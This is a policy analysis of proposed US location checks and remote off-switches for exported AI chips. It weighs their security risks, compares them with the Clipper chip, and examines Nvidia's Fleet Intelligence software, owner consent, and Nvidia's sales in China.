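CAIS Action Fund replies that most of this exposure already exists. GPUs answer attestation requests, Nvidia distributes firmware updates, and operators record each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. The group says location software would use the same authenticated channels, run separately from the customer's work, and be unable to change the chip's performance. The reply works well for location reporting, but O'Grady's worst cases, such as a hospital losing its computers, mostly depend on remote disablement.

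### What an attacker could gain from a location check

A stolen ping key would help a smuggler, but it would not let the thief stop the chip or read its data. If the chip used the same key for confidential computing, the thief could also impersonate the chip to a tenant and receive the tenant's data. If engineers keep the ping key separate from the chip's main identity, a theft should affect only the location system.

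Attackers could also target the landmark servers. IAPS estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 of them, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who controlled a landmark could falsify its timings without interfering with the network. An intruder could make an honest owner's chip look distant, but a quick reply to any other nearby landmark would show that the chip was where it should be. If a compromised server in Singapore falsely reported quick replies from a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, however, slow replies to the other servers would not contradict it, because a slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away. Attacks on the landmarks are therefore more useful to smugglers than to anyone who wants to harm honest owners.

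The timing data would be of limited use to a spy. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that such tracking gives a general, country-level location. CAIS Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles, which still wouldn't identify a building. The register of chips is much more sensitive, since it could show how many chips each company has at each site and how fast it is adding more. Nvidia and its distributors already hold parts of this information, but a single government register would be a more attractive target. In 2006, an attack through Chinese servers forced BIS to replace hundreds of its computers, according to The Washington Post.

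O'Grady's concern about American military machines has less force now than when he wrote. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment covers exported chips, so chips in a Pentagon data centre in Virginia would not have to answer pings or appear in the register. Nvidia might still ship the same firmware everywhere, in which case those chips would also contain the unused code.

The most serious risk from a report-only check is a bug in its code. The check would run in privileged firmware and accept messages from outside, so a bug could let an attacker take over the chip. Engineers can keep the risk small because the check only needs to accept a fixed-length random number and return a signature, which is close to what attestation already does. The GPU also normally has no internet connection of its own, so software on the host server would pass the messages along, and the owner could isolate that software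 from everything else.

The supporters are probably right that the added technical risk is modest, since anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware-signing key could already do far more damage than a location check would make possible. But their reply doesn't address the effect of making a feature compulsory. If researchers find a security flaw in an optional service, a security team can switch it off the same day and wait for a patch. Under the amendment, disabling the mechanism would count as evidence of tampering, so a company might have to choose between leaving a known flaw exposed and being suspected of smuggling. The Commerce Department could solve this by letting owners suspend the check during an emergency if they told the department immediately.

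Old chips need a similar exception. Once a maker stops issuing patches, an owner who must keep the check running could be stuck with an unpatched flaw. Ending the requirement when support ends would solve this, but officials would no longer be able to monitor older chips that smugglers may still want.

### What happens when a chip needs permission

The consequences of failure are much worse for a chip that stops when its licence expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, considers what would follow if attackers went after the licensing authority instead of the chip. Stealing the authority's signing key would let them issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch would no longer control anything. It would not let them turn chips off, because these chips stop when a signature fails to arrive, and a thief can only supply more signatures. (A chip that obeyed a shutdown command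 would have the opposite weakness, and that is the design Reber's warning fits best.)

An attacker who wanted an outage would destroy the key or cut the connection. Petrie notes that if every copy of the key were gone, the chips would be permanently disabled. His main design builds the matching public key into the circuitry to prevent anyone from changing it, so the loss or theft of the key would be hard to repair. After a theft, the authority could not tell chips in the field to stop accepting the stolen key.

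A temporary failure of the licensing service would be less serious if licences lasted longer. If each licence lasted seven days, expiry times were spread evenly, and owners renewed at the last moment, a 12-hour outage would stop about 7% of the chips and a week-long outage would stop all of them. If owners renewed halfway through each licence, no chip would stop for the first three and a half days of an outage. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But in his design a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so a data centre that lost power while the licensing service was down could not restart its chips, however much time their licences had left.

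The longer a licence lasts, the longer a thief can use a stolen chip before it needs another licence. But if licences are shorter, the service issuing them has to handle more requests, and chips depend on it more. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 separate security circuits, and two licences a day for each circuit. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

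Some researchers who favour hardware controls acknowledge the danger. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing selected kinds of work on a chip, and lists "collateral damage" and a "single point of failure" as the weaknesses of shutting down the whole chip. Enforcement is the function whose failure would do the most harm, but Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which assesses the technical feasibility of 20 mechanisms, finds that enforcement built into hardware is among the least mature.

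| What goes wrong | Location check that only reports | Chip that needs a renewable licence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the operator's signing key | The thief can pose as a landmark and learn roughly where chips are | The thief can license any chip |
| The operator loses every copy of the key | Checks pause until there is a new key, and chips keep working | Chips stop as licences expire, perhaps permanently |
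| The servers fail | Locations go unconfirmed | Chips stop as licences expire, or after a power cut |
| An intruder controls the servers | False reports of where chips are | The intruder can refuse licences to one owner or to everyone |
| The records leak | Rivals learn who has which chips | The same, and perhaps which chips are running |
| The new firmware has a bug | A possible way into the chip | The same, and the bug could stop the chip by itself |

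Location verification and remote disablement both create a risk of leaked records and faulty firmware. Only remote disablement could cause a mass outage, unless a bug in the location software lets an attacker take over the chip.

The difference disappears if an authority makes a chip's permission to run depend on its location, a possibility that both IAPS and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raise. A broken landmark server or a slow internet connection could then shut down an honest owner's data centre, whereas in a report-only system it would only create paperwork.

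### The Clipper chip

Critics of the bill, including Reber, often compare these mechanisms with the Clipper chip of 1993. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), AT&T had announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement that encrypted calls strongly but let the government decrypt them, and persuaded AT&T to use it.

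Two Clipper devices agreed on a session key, a temporary secret for encrypting the call. Each device then sent a 128-bit packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which held the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum, and a copy of the session key encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Two government escrow agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct that permanent key. To listen to a call, agents would intercept the packet, use the serial number to obtain both halves, and rebuild the permanent key to decrypt the session key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a valid packet, which was supposed to stop users from leaving the packet out.

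In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested that last rule. The NSA had given him a card containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish his findings. He found that the receiving chip relied on the checksum to decide whether a packet was valid. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random packets until one passed. The user could then encrypt with the full strength of the NSA's cipher while sending a packet that was useless to a wiretapper.

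Blaze showed that users could shut the government out, not that a stranger could get in, so O'Grady is wrong to write that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". The National Institute of Standards and Technology defended the scheme that June in a reply preserved as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994). It said the design still met its basic objective and stressed that the technology was "strictly voluntary" for the private sector.

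Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his discovery, partly because a growing database of users' keys was such an attractive target. Cost was another reason, since AT&T's device sold for more than $1,000 when software encryption was becoming almost free. No other company ever made a full product based on the scheme. By the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed the export rules it had used to promote escrow.

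The location check resembles Clipper in some respects. It would give an outside party a power that works through the product's own security system, and the government would again use export rules to bring it about. The register of chips would be a central target, as the escrow database was. As with the flaw Blaze found, the person with the most reason to defeat the check would have the hardware in hand. That suggests a smuggler might evade the check, but not that honest owners would be less secure.

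The Clipper chip's main purpose was to let the government read encrypted conversations. The comparison fails on this point because a location check doesn't need a customer's encryption keys or access to the chip's memory. This is the strongest of the three differences that CAIS Action Fund lists. The group also says the check would need no new hardware, but firmware that only Nvidia can sign may restrict an owner almost as much as a circuit would. Its third difference is that companies would control the process and tell the government only about confirmed diversions. The June 2026 amendment weakens that claim by letting the Commerce Department keep the register.

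An off-switch would not need to decrypt anything either, but the chips would eventually stop working if the licensing authority lost its keys. Clipper did not carry this risk, because if the escrow agencies had lost all their keys, only the wiretaps would have failed and the telephones would have kept working.

Built-in controls can benefit customers. CNAS (2024) contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. The Enclave restricts what people can do with the device, but it also protects customers' data and helps deter theft.

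### Weaknesses in attestation hardware

Both sides rely on attestation more than the recent evidence justifies. A GPU in confidential computing mode works alongside the server's main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, which has its own attestation system. Since 2025, researchers have broken these processors' protections several times.

In 2025 a team at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers with a device costing less than €50. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. An attacker could then pass off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and run work unprotected while appearing secure. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) shows how to forge attestation evidence on Intel servers after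 brief physical access.

All three attacks required physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside the scope of what their products protect against. Other attacks use only software. Tom's Hardware reported that one of these, Fabricked, forged AMD's attestation reports with a 100% success rate, and *Mior* (2026) describes another on the same AMD technology.

A customer can also verify a genuine server but end up sending data to a compromised one, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and described in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The remote attestation protocol established what software was running but not which machine it was on. Sardar's team tested seven ways of linking the two, and none prevented the problem. Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp was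 among the affected products.

None of these attacks extracted the identity key from an Nvidia GPU. They also matter less for a location check than for a tenant verifying a GPU. A tenant usually accepts any genuine GPU, so an attacker can use a report from another machine. But a location verifier checks one particular chip, and a report from any other chip would have the wrong identity.

They still cast doubt on the check's reliability. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000, and they note that earlier work put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000. Extracting a key from a GPU may likewise require an expensive laboratory today and become much cheaper later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well the H100's private key is secured. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says most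 AI chips appear not to have been tested by leading outside security experts, and warns that fixing a flaw in the silicon could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

A location check might also attract new attackers to the root of trust. Today the main reward for breaking a GPU's attestation is access to tenants' data. If the same hardware also blocked smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, smugglers would have a reason to pay for attacks on it, and a method that worked for them might later work against tenants. This is probably the best argument that even a report-only check would make chips less secure. Using a separate key for the location check would help, but a technique that extracted one key might well extract the other.

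The same research also supports the other side. Attackers already have reason to go after the root of trust, and these weaknesses will remain if Congress drops the bill. A government that depended on the hardware would have a reason to insist on better testing, which would also benefit tenants. Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed their attack, some services began checking where their hardware was, to make sure it was in a secure data centre where a hostile owner couldn't tamper with it. A ping accurate to 50 miles could not confirm this, but the services' response shows that location checks can be a security measure as well as a risk.

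### Safeguards and their limits

Engineers could reduce most of these risks, although no single measure deals with all of them.

| Safeguard | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Outsiders can look for bugs and hidden functions | Buyers still can't easily confirm that a chip matches the published design |
| Independent audit | Testers may find flaws before attackers do | Each new firmware version needs another audit |
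| Split keys | No single thief or official can act alone | The key-holders can act together, and absences can cause outages |
| Report-only operation | A failed server or stolen key cannot stop a chip | Records can leak, and an update could add new powers |
| Separate location key | A stolen key does not expose tenants | One method of attack might extract both keys |

The NSA kept the Clipper chip's cipher secret until 1998, so outsiders could not judge it before the scheme ended. But the agency let Blaze test a card and publish the results, and he found a flaw that the designers had missed or tolerated. Each Clipper key was split between two escrow agencies, and agents needed both parts to reconstruct it. This protected against a single dishonest agency but did not address the concerns of people who distrusted the government as a whole.

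Splitting a licensing key involves a trade-off between the risk of theft and the risk of outages. Suppose five organisations share the power to sign licences, and each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the service is down about 4.9% of the time. If any three are enough, it is down about 0.001% of the time, but a thief needs to compromise only three. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not affect every chip, though this gives the authority more keys to protect.

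Location checks could work without a key that can be stolen if Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method proved secure. The method depends on differences of milliseconds, but each measurement took about 2.9 seconds in their tests on 24 H200s. Moving a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen adds at least 26 ms to the round trip, and a smuggler who made the measurement run 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide the move. Tee and Happel acknowledge that faster computation could defeat the method and say it needs more testing against attackers.

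Report-only operation is the most valuable safeguard because it limits the damage when the others fail. However, it may depend entirely on the firmware, which Nvidia can change. If updates also required the owner's signature, as Caliptra can support, the owner could block an update that added a shutdown function. The owner could also use this veto to refuse the location check, but the verifier would notice the missing replies and could send an inspector. An off-switch cannot allow such a veto because the people it is meant to stop would use it.

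Inspections avoid adding code to the chip, but they carry other security risks. The attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues required only brief physical access to a server, which an inspector would have. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that officials could ask owners to send randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would check and return them. A foreign owner who feared tampering by the US government might reasonably prefer to have the chip answer a ping.

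## Does the owner's consent change what a location check is?

In December 2025, four months after its security chief's post against kill switches, Nvidia announced software that could support a location check. It called the software an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping GPUs running well, and did not mention smuggling. The same week, Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, according to a Reuters report carried in The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia now calls the product Fleet Intelligence, and in November 2026 it announced that foreign neoclouds must use it. The company announced no change to the software, only to who may decline it. Fleet Intelligence is therefore a good case for testing whether a location check is something different when the owner cannot refuse it.

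### How Fleet Intelligence works

An operator first adds a node, a server that holds GPUs, in Nvidia's web portal. A wizard then provides the commands for installing a small program called the agent, according to the *Inventory* page of NVIDIA's user guide. The agent runs on the server's Linux operating system, not inside the GPU. It uses less than 100 MB of memory and less than 1% of the processor, according to the notes that accompany the code (NVIDIA, 2026).

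The agent collects telemetry, such as each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed and memory errors, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service checks the telemetry for signs of trouble and recommends repairs. The operator sees the results on a dashboard, for the whole fleet or for one "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same site.

Fleet Intelligence also runs an attestation check on each GPU once a day, or whenever the operator asks. Nvidia describes the check in a post on the product's general release, which Martin dates to May 2026. The agent collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation server, which returns a pass or a fail. The result appears on the dashboard, and the operator can include it in a downloadable report.

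The attestation check does not establish where the chip is. A compute zone records where the operator enrolled a server, so it relies on the operator's declaration rather than a measurement. Nvidia has published very little about how it would infer a country. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* cites Reuters' sources as saying the software would use communication delays, and The Decoder adds that it does not rely on GPS. This sounds like ping-based location verification. But Nvidia's posts give no positions for the servers, no time limits and no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how hard the check would be to fool.

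Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but the May post says attestation works only on the later two. That leaves a large gap for export enforcement, since many of the controlled chips already in use are Hoppers. Hopper chips can attest in confidential computing mode, and engineers built their rudimentary location prototype on an H100, so the hardware does not explain the gap. If the country check relies on the same signatures, the only evidence of a Hopper chip's location would be the host server's report.

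Nvidia says the software is read-only and can't change how a GPU is configured or operates, so it can't disable a chip. Customers can check this for the agent, whose source code Nvidia has published. They can also write a sample of the data to a local file to see what the agent would send out. They can't inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way.

The open code reassures a wary owner but does little for an export-control official. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone alter the agent, so a smuggler could make it report false temperatures or a false site. The smuggler could not forge the GPU's signature, but if Nvidia timed only the agent's replies, a server in Singapore could answer promptly while passing on signed measurements from a GPU in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the GPU itself would have to sign each timed challenge. The agent also has an offline mode that saves its data to files,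 which suits a data centre without an internet connection, but a saved file has no travel time from which to estimate distance.

### What Foster says Nvidia told him

In an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Representative Foster said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the Chip Security Act's location requirements. Nvidia never put this in writing and has not confirmed his account. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the account more fully.

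Foster's account is plausible, since Nvidia had already told Reuters that its software could indicate which country a chip was in. But the account is imprecise. Inspections and company statements would also satisfy the act, so an assurance that Nvidia could comply might mean very little. Foster says the assurance came up in discussions of technical safeguards, which suggests that the representatives meant pings or something similar. Even then, they may have meant only that Nvidia could build a check, not that the check would defeat a determined smuggler.

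The magazine had also asked Nvidia in October whether Fleet Intelligence could be used against smuggling. Nvidia declined to answer directly, replying that governments and the media had found only insignificant diversion, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in writing that Nvidia had developed and deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

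Within a year, Nvidia went from describing the software as a way to maximise uptime to describing it as a way to catch smugglers. An operator who installed the agent in May to find overheating GPUs agreed to its use for maintaining uptime, but may never have considered its use against smuggling. Foster said he did not ask the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting tracking tools voluntarily.

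### What changes when the owner cannot refuse

People who object to a mandate on grounds of consent think a location check the owner chooses is a different kind of thing from one the owner must accept, even if the hardware is the same. Similarly, hardly anybody would call a runner's watch and a court-ordered ankle tag the same kind of device, though both can contain the same satellite receiver. The runner can take the watch off and decide who sees the route, but the person wearing the tag can do neither.

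Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety don't address this difference when they point out that chips already transmit telemetry. That telemetry normally goes to the owner, and it reaches Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service only if the owner installs the agent. Sending more data over the same channel is a small engineering change, but sending it to a government that can punish the owner is a larger step.

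Whether the compulsory check counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. Taipei Times (August 2025) defined a backdoor as a "hidden method" of getting round a system's normal security controls. Under that definition, a check that Congress enacts in public is not a backdoor, whether or not the owner consents. Nvidia also used this narrower sense when it said there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. A broader definition covers any means of access that works against the owner's wishes, so a check the owner refuses would be a backdoor even if it were public. Much of the argument about the word comes from people using these two definitions without saying which.

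Making a tool compulsory can also change how people describe it. When Nvidia announced its new requirement, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) described Fleet Intelligence in its page title as "hardware-level location tracking". Fleet Intelligence's agent is a program on the host server, and a year earlier Nvidia had said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology. One page title is weak evidence of what customers believe, but they could easily make the same mistake.

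Consent makes a more concrete difference to the engineering. A voluntary tool can rely on the owner's cooperation. Its code can be open, its telemetry can be customisable, and the owner can uninstall it, because an owner who wants accurate readings has no reason to interfere. A compulsory check has to work even when the owner may want it to fail. Its designers would have to move the important part from an editable program into firmware that only Nvidia can sign, and treat missing reports or tampering as suspicious. A mandate would therefore have to remove or work around most of the features that make Fleet Intelligence acceptable to owners. This supports the argument from consent better than any comparison with ankle tags, because it shows that consent changes the product as well as how people feel about it.

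### Why a smuggler will not opt in

Supporters of a mandate reply that someone who plans to send chips to China won't install a program that reveals where they are, so a voluntary check would only show officials where the chips of owners who follow the rules are. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls for location verification to become "a standard practice" partly for this reason.

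Suppose a region has 500,000 controlled chips, of which smugglers have diverted 5,000, or 1%. If a fifth of the honest owners' chips run a voluntary check and none of the smugglers' do, 401,000 chips go unchecked, including the 5,000 diverted ones. An unchecked chip then has about a 1.2% chance of being diverted, barely higher than the 1% for any chip in the region. If a rule gets 99% of the honest owners' chips checked, only 9,950 go unchecked, and about half of those are diverted. The check works the same way in both cases, but a missing result is much stronger evidence of diversion when nearly all honest owners take part.

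A location check can reveal missing chips only if somebody has a list of the chips that should respond. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers the servers that operators enrol, so an unenrolled server doesn't show up as missing unless Nvidia compares the enrolments with its sales records. Even with a full list, investigators could trace a missing chip only to its last known buyer, which might be a shell company with an empty office.

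A voluntary check still has uses. A cloud company can find out whether a contractor has moved its machines, and an exporter can support a licence application with evidence that earlier shipments stayed put. In May 2025, Foster himself described a system in which data centres would verify the presence of their chips with cryptographic challenges, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). These uses help honest companies clear themselves and let officials spend their limited time elsewhere. But a voluntary tool can't find a company that doesn't take part, so the supporters are right on the narrow question of detection.

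### Between a free choice and a mandate

Nvidia has already tried some arrangements that fall between the two. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider that refuses loses only that status, so it still has a meaningful choice. But a smuggler can also do without the status, so the condition mainly screens companies that value a long relationship with Nvidia.

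The requirement that followed on 30 November goes further. A foreign neocloud can presumably avoid it only by not buying. Some companies will accept it gladly if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that if promising to use the tool helped his customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also worried that new US licensing rules for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil could end up "vilifying an entire region". His consent is willing even though it is conditional, but a firm whose whole business depends on Nvidia's chips is in a poor position to bargain.

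If the check is a condition of sale, the buyer at least knows about it before paying. Extending it to machines already sold would be quite different, because those customers agreed to no such term and may have built their business around the chips. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), pointed out that Nvidia had given no start date and had not said whether older equipment would need the software. It also cautioned readers not to mistake the tool for a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system.

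Conditions of sale are weak against smuggling because a contract binds only the company that signs it. If the first buyer resells the servers, the next owner has promised nothing and can wipe the agent from the disk. Nvidia might notice that the agent has stopped reporting and refuse to sell the first buyer more chips, but that won't deter a company that exists for one large deal. The requirement also doesn't cover American neoclouds or buyers that are not cloud providers. A check in the firmware would stay on the chip whoever owned it, which makes it more effective but also means that later owners would be subject to a check they had never accepted.

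Location checks can also differ in who receives the results. Under Fleet Intelligence, the data goes to Nvidia's service, and customers use it for BIS audits. The government doesn't receive the data directly, but it may be able to get it from Nvidia. Huang has promised the Senate that Nvidia will share information with the US government, and Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would let the Commerce Department demand records from chip designers. Officials, by contrast, worry that a company that profits from each sale may be slow to report a good customer. According to Hendrix, Senator Tim Scott asked at the December hearing whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He was asking about trust in general, but the question also applies to a chipmaker that keeps the only record of where its products went.

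A third party, which CSET prefers, would avoid that conflict of interest. It could also give BIS much less information than a register would. Officials looking for diversion need to know which chips failed to prove that they were outside China, but they don't need to track how many GPUs a bank in Jakarta keeps at each site. The third party could hold the full records and report only the failures that the owner had not explained within, say, two weeks. An American court could still order an American firm to hand over the full records. A firm in the buyer's own country would be harder for the US government to compel, but BIS might not trust it, so the two governments would probably have to agree on the auditor in advance.

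| Arrangement | Can the owner refuse? | Who sees the results | Use against smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tool | Yes, freely | The owner and Nvidia | Honest companies can clear themselves |
| Condition of partner status | Yes, by giving up the status | The owner and Nvidia | Screens companies that want the status |
| Condition of sale | Only by not buying | The owner and Nvidia, with BIS audits | Covers the first buyer but may lose the chip at resale |
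| Mandate, with a third party holding the records | No | The third party, which passes unexplained failures to BIS | Makes silence suspicious |
| Mandate, with a government register | No | BIS | Makes silence suspicious and helps to trace past owners |

The two sides are partly arguing about different columns of this table. A system can detect smugglers only if nearly everyone takes part, but a government doesn't have to hold the full map of chip locations. A mandate run by a third party therefore gives supporters most of what they want and addresses much of the objection about who is watching. It would not satisfy people who think owners must be able to refuse, but neither would any other system that catches smugglers.

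### From reporting to disablement

Some owners who would tolerate a report-only check on its own still oppose it because they expect it to lead to an off-switch. Their best evidence is Foster's own plans. On 5 May 2025, Reuters reported that he intended to introduce a bill that covered both tracking chips and "preventing those chips from booting up" without a proper licence under the export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he later co-sponsored, required only location verification at first, with a study of further measures.

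Foster has now revived the second part. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, and Newsroom America reports that the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. It is unclear from the published summaries what the chip would connect to, or whether the licence would expire. If "connect" means joining other chips, an unlicensed GPU might still run small jobs alone but would be of little use for training a large model, which needs thousands of GPUs working together. All but the mildest versions of this system would amount to remote disablement. Foster also expects "a lot of political pressure" on companies to validate where chips are, so he apparently sees location checks and operating licences as parts of one system.

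Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for a group of customers in less than twelve months, without Congress passing a law. An owner could fairly conclude that a promise to keep a tool voluntary doesn't last long under political pressure. But the tool gained no power over the chip when it became compulsory. Critics who cite it as proof that reporting leads to disablement confuse losing the right to refuse a tool with adding a new function to it. Still, a company that must run the agent might also have to accept later versions, and it would learn little about those from its original agreement. Open code is a safeguard here, because customers could see whether an update had stopped being read-only.

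The limits in the bill support the opposite view, although people sometimes overstate them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a draft that would prohibit any feature able to disable a chip "without due process". It adds that the draft put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The June 2026 amendment gives weaker protection because it neither orders nor forbids a kill switch. But the drafters removed the study on modifying chips, and that was still a step away from disablement.

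A location check also lacks the firmware and licensing authority that an off-switch depends on. The location system would supply some of what an off-switch needs, mainly the list of chips and owners and a reason for refusing a licence. That would make an off-switch easier to add, perhaps considerably, but someone would still have to decide to add it.

A successful location check could itself create pressure for an off switch. If a ping showed that 2,000 GPUs had probably left Malaysia for China, Washington could prosecute the exporter and refuse further sales, but the GPUs would keep working. Senators who heard that officials knew about the chips but could do nothing to them might well ask for a way to switch them off. On the other hand, a check that deterred most smuggling would reduce the number of such cases and weaken the argument for Foster's bill.

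If Congress rejected the Chip Security Act and its location check, the case for Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting would remain. His plan is older than the act, and the smuggling he cites to support it would continue.

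## Would customers buy elsewhere?

Owners who fear that a location check will lead to an off-switch can buy different chips. Opponents of the Chip Security Act predict that many would, but a group of six companies told Congress in June 2026 that the law would increase sales.

### Who would leave, and for whom

Mike Flynn of the trade group ITI makes the most specific forecast of losses. He predicts in DQIndia that Chinese companies would market their chips as "tracking-free", and that American allies would then have to choose between faster American hardware and Chinese hardware they might think more private. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to gain as well, because buyers may see their products as less political.

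Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* also warns of customers turning to suppliers in China, Europe and Israel, but the reason it gives is export licensing, which it says is slow, makes technical support harder and can come with burdensome conditions. If licensing drives customers away, a location check that sped it up could help keep them.

A foreign buyer who wanted to avoid the check could buy a non-American chip or rent American chips inside the United States, where the bill doesn't cover them. Switching to AMD or Intel wouldn't help, because the bill would apply to their chips too. A bank in Jakarta, for example, could rent GPUs in Virginia and stay off the register. Nvidia would lose the bank as a direct customer but would still sell the chips to the cloud company. The prediction that the bill would harm American chipmakers therefore depends on buyers switching to foreign chips.

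Whether customers would leave also depends on which function they object to. In a made-up example, an operator can do the same work with $100 million of American GPUs or $140 million of foreign ones. If the only risk is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a leaked register costs it $50 million, the expected loss is $50,000, which doesn't justify spending another $40 million. If the operator sees a 5% chance of a remote shutdown that would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million and leaving is cheaper. A government buyer might leave on principle even if the odds were much lower. Flynn adds a third function, workload verification, which he says the latest version of the bill raised in March 2026. Many companies would probably object much more to Washington asking what their chips compute than to it asking where they are.

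### Nvidia's sales in China

China is the only large market where a government has publicly accused Nvidia's chips of containing tracking or shutdown functions, so it looks like the natural place to test whether customers would buy elsewhere. In its filings, Nvidia reported $17.1 billion in revenue from China and Hong Kong for the year to January 2025, about 13% of its total. By the quarter that ended in July 2025, China's share of data-centre sales had fallen to a low single-digit percentage, according to Alpha Spread's *Q2-2026 Earnings Call* (2025), a summary of Nvidia's call with investors.

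Nvidia reports revenue but not market share. The usual share figures come from Jensen Huang, who was arguing against export controls when he gave them. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and in October 2025 that it had reached zero. The fall to 50% happened almost entirely before the Chip Security Act was introduced, while the US government was banning exports of successive Nvidia chips to China.

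The quarterly figures show how the causes overlap:

| Period | What Washington allowed | What Beijing did | Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | H20 sales until April | Made no public complaint about backdoors | About $4.6 billion of H20s |
| May to July 2025 | No H20 shipments | Summoned Nvidia four days after the quarter ended | No H20s to China |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Some H20 sales under licence | Discouraged companies from buying | About $60 million of H20s under the licences |
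| August to October 2026 | H200 sales under licence | Let in limited numbers | $2.4 billion of licensed chips |

The biggest drop in Nvidia's H20 sales to China, more than $4 billion in a single quarter, came before the CAC raised its concerns. The US government had stopped those sales, so the drop doesn't show whether customers trusted the chips. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s that quarter to a customer outside China, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call, but that sale also came before the CAC's concerns.

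The next period is better evidence for the opponents. The US government was now issuing licences, but Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under them. That is about 5,000 chips at $12,000 each, the price implied by Nvidia's July order for 300,000 more. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that November that large orders had never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

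Some Chinese companies may have avoided the chip because they believed it was unsafe. But Chinese officials had also told them not to buy it, Washington expected 15% of the revenue, and buyers could hope for a better American chip soon. Any of these could have reduced orders even if no buyer worried about backdoors. The official guidance also cited security, so a company's own explanation might not show whether it was worried about the chip or about defying its regulator.

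Chinese companies then bought $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H20's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, AsiaOne reported. According to the *2026 Annual Report*, the licence Washington granted in February 2026 required the H200s to undergo inspection in the United States before shipment. That would alarm a buyer who seriously feared American tampering, so the purchases suggest that private Chinese companies will accept the risk when the chip is good enough and both governments allow it.

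China was a small part of Nvidia's business by then. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the quarter's data-centre revenue, which Nvidia reported as $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. Losing most of the Chinese market cost Nvidia a lot of money, but the company kept growing.

### What customers outside China have done

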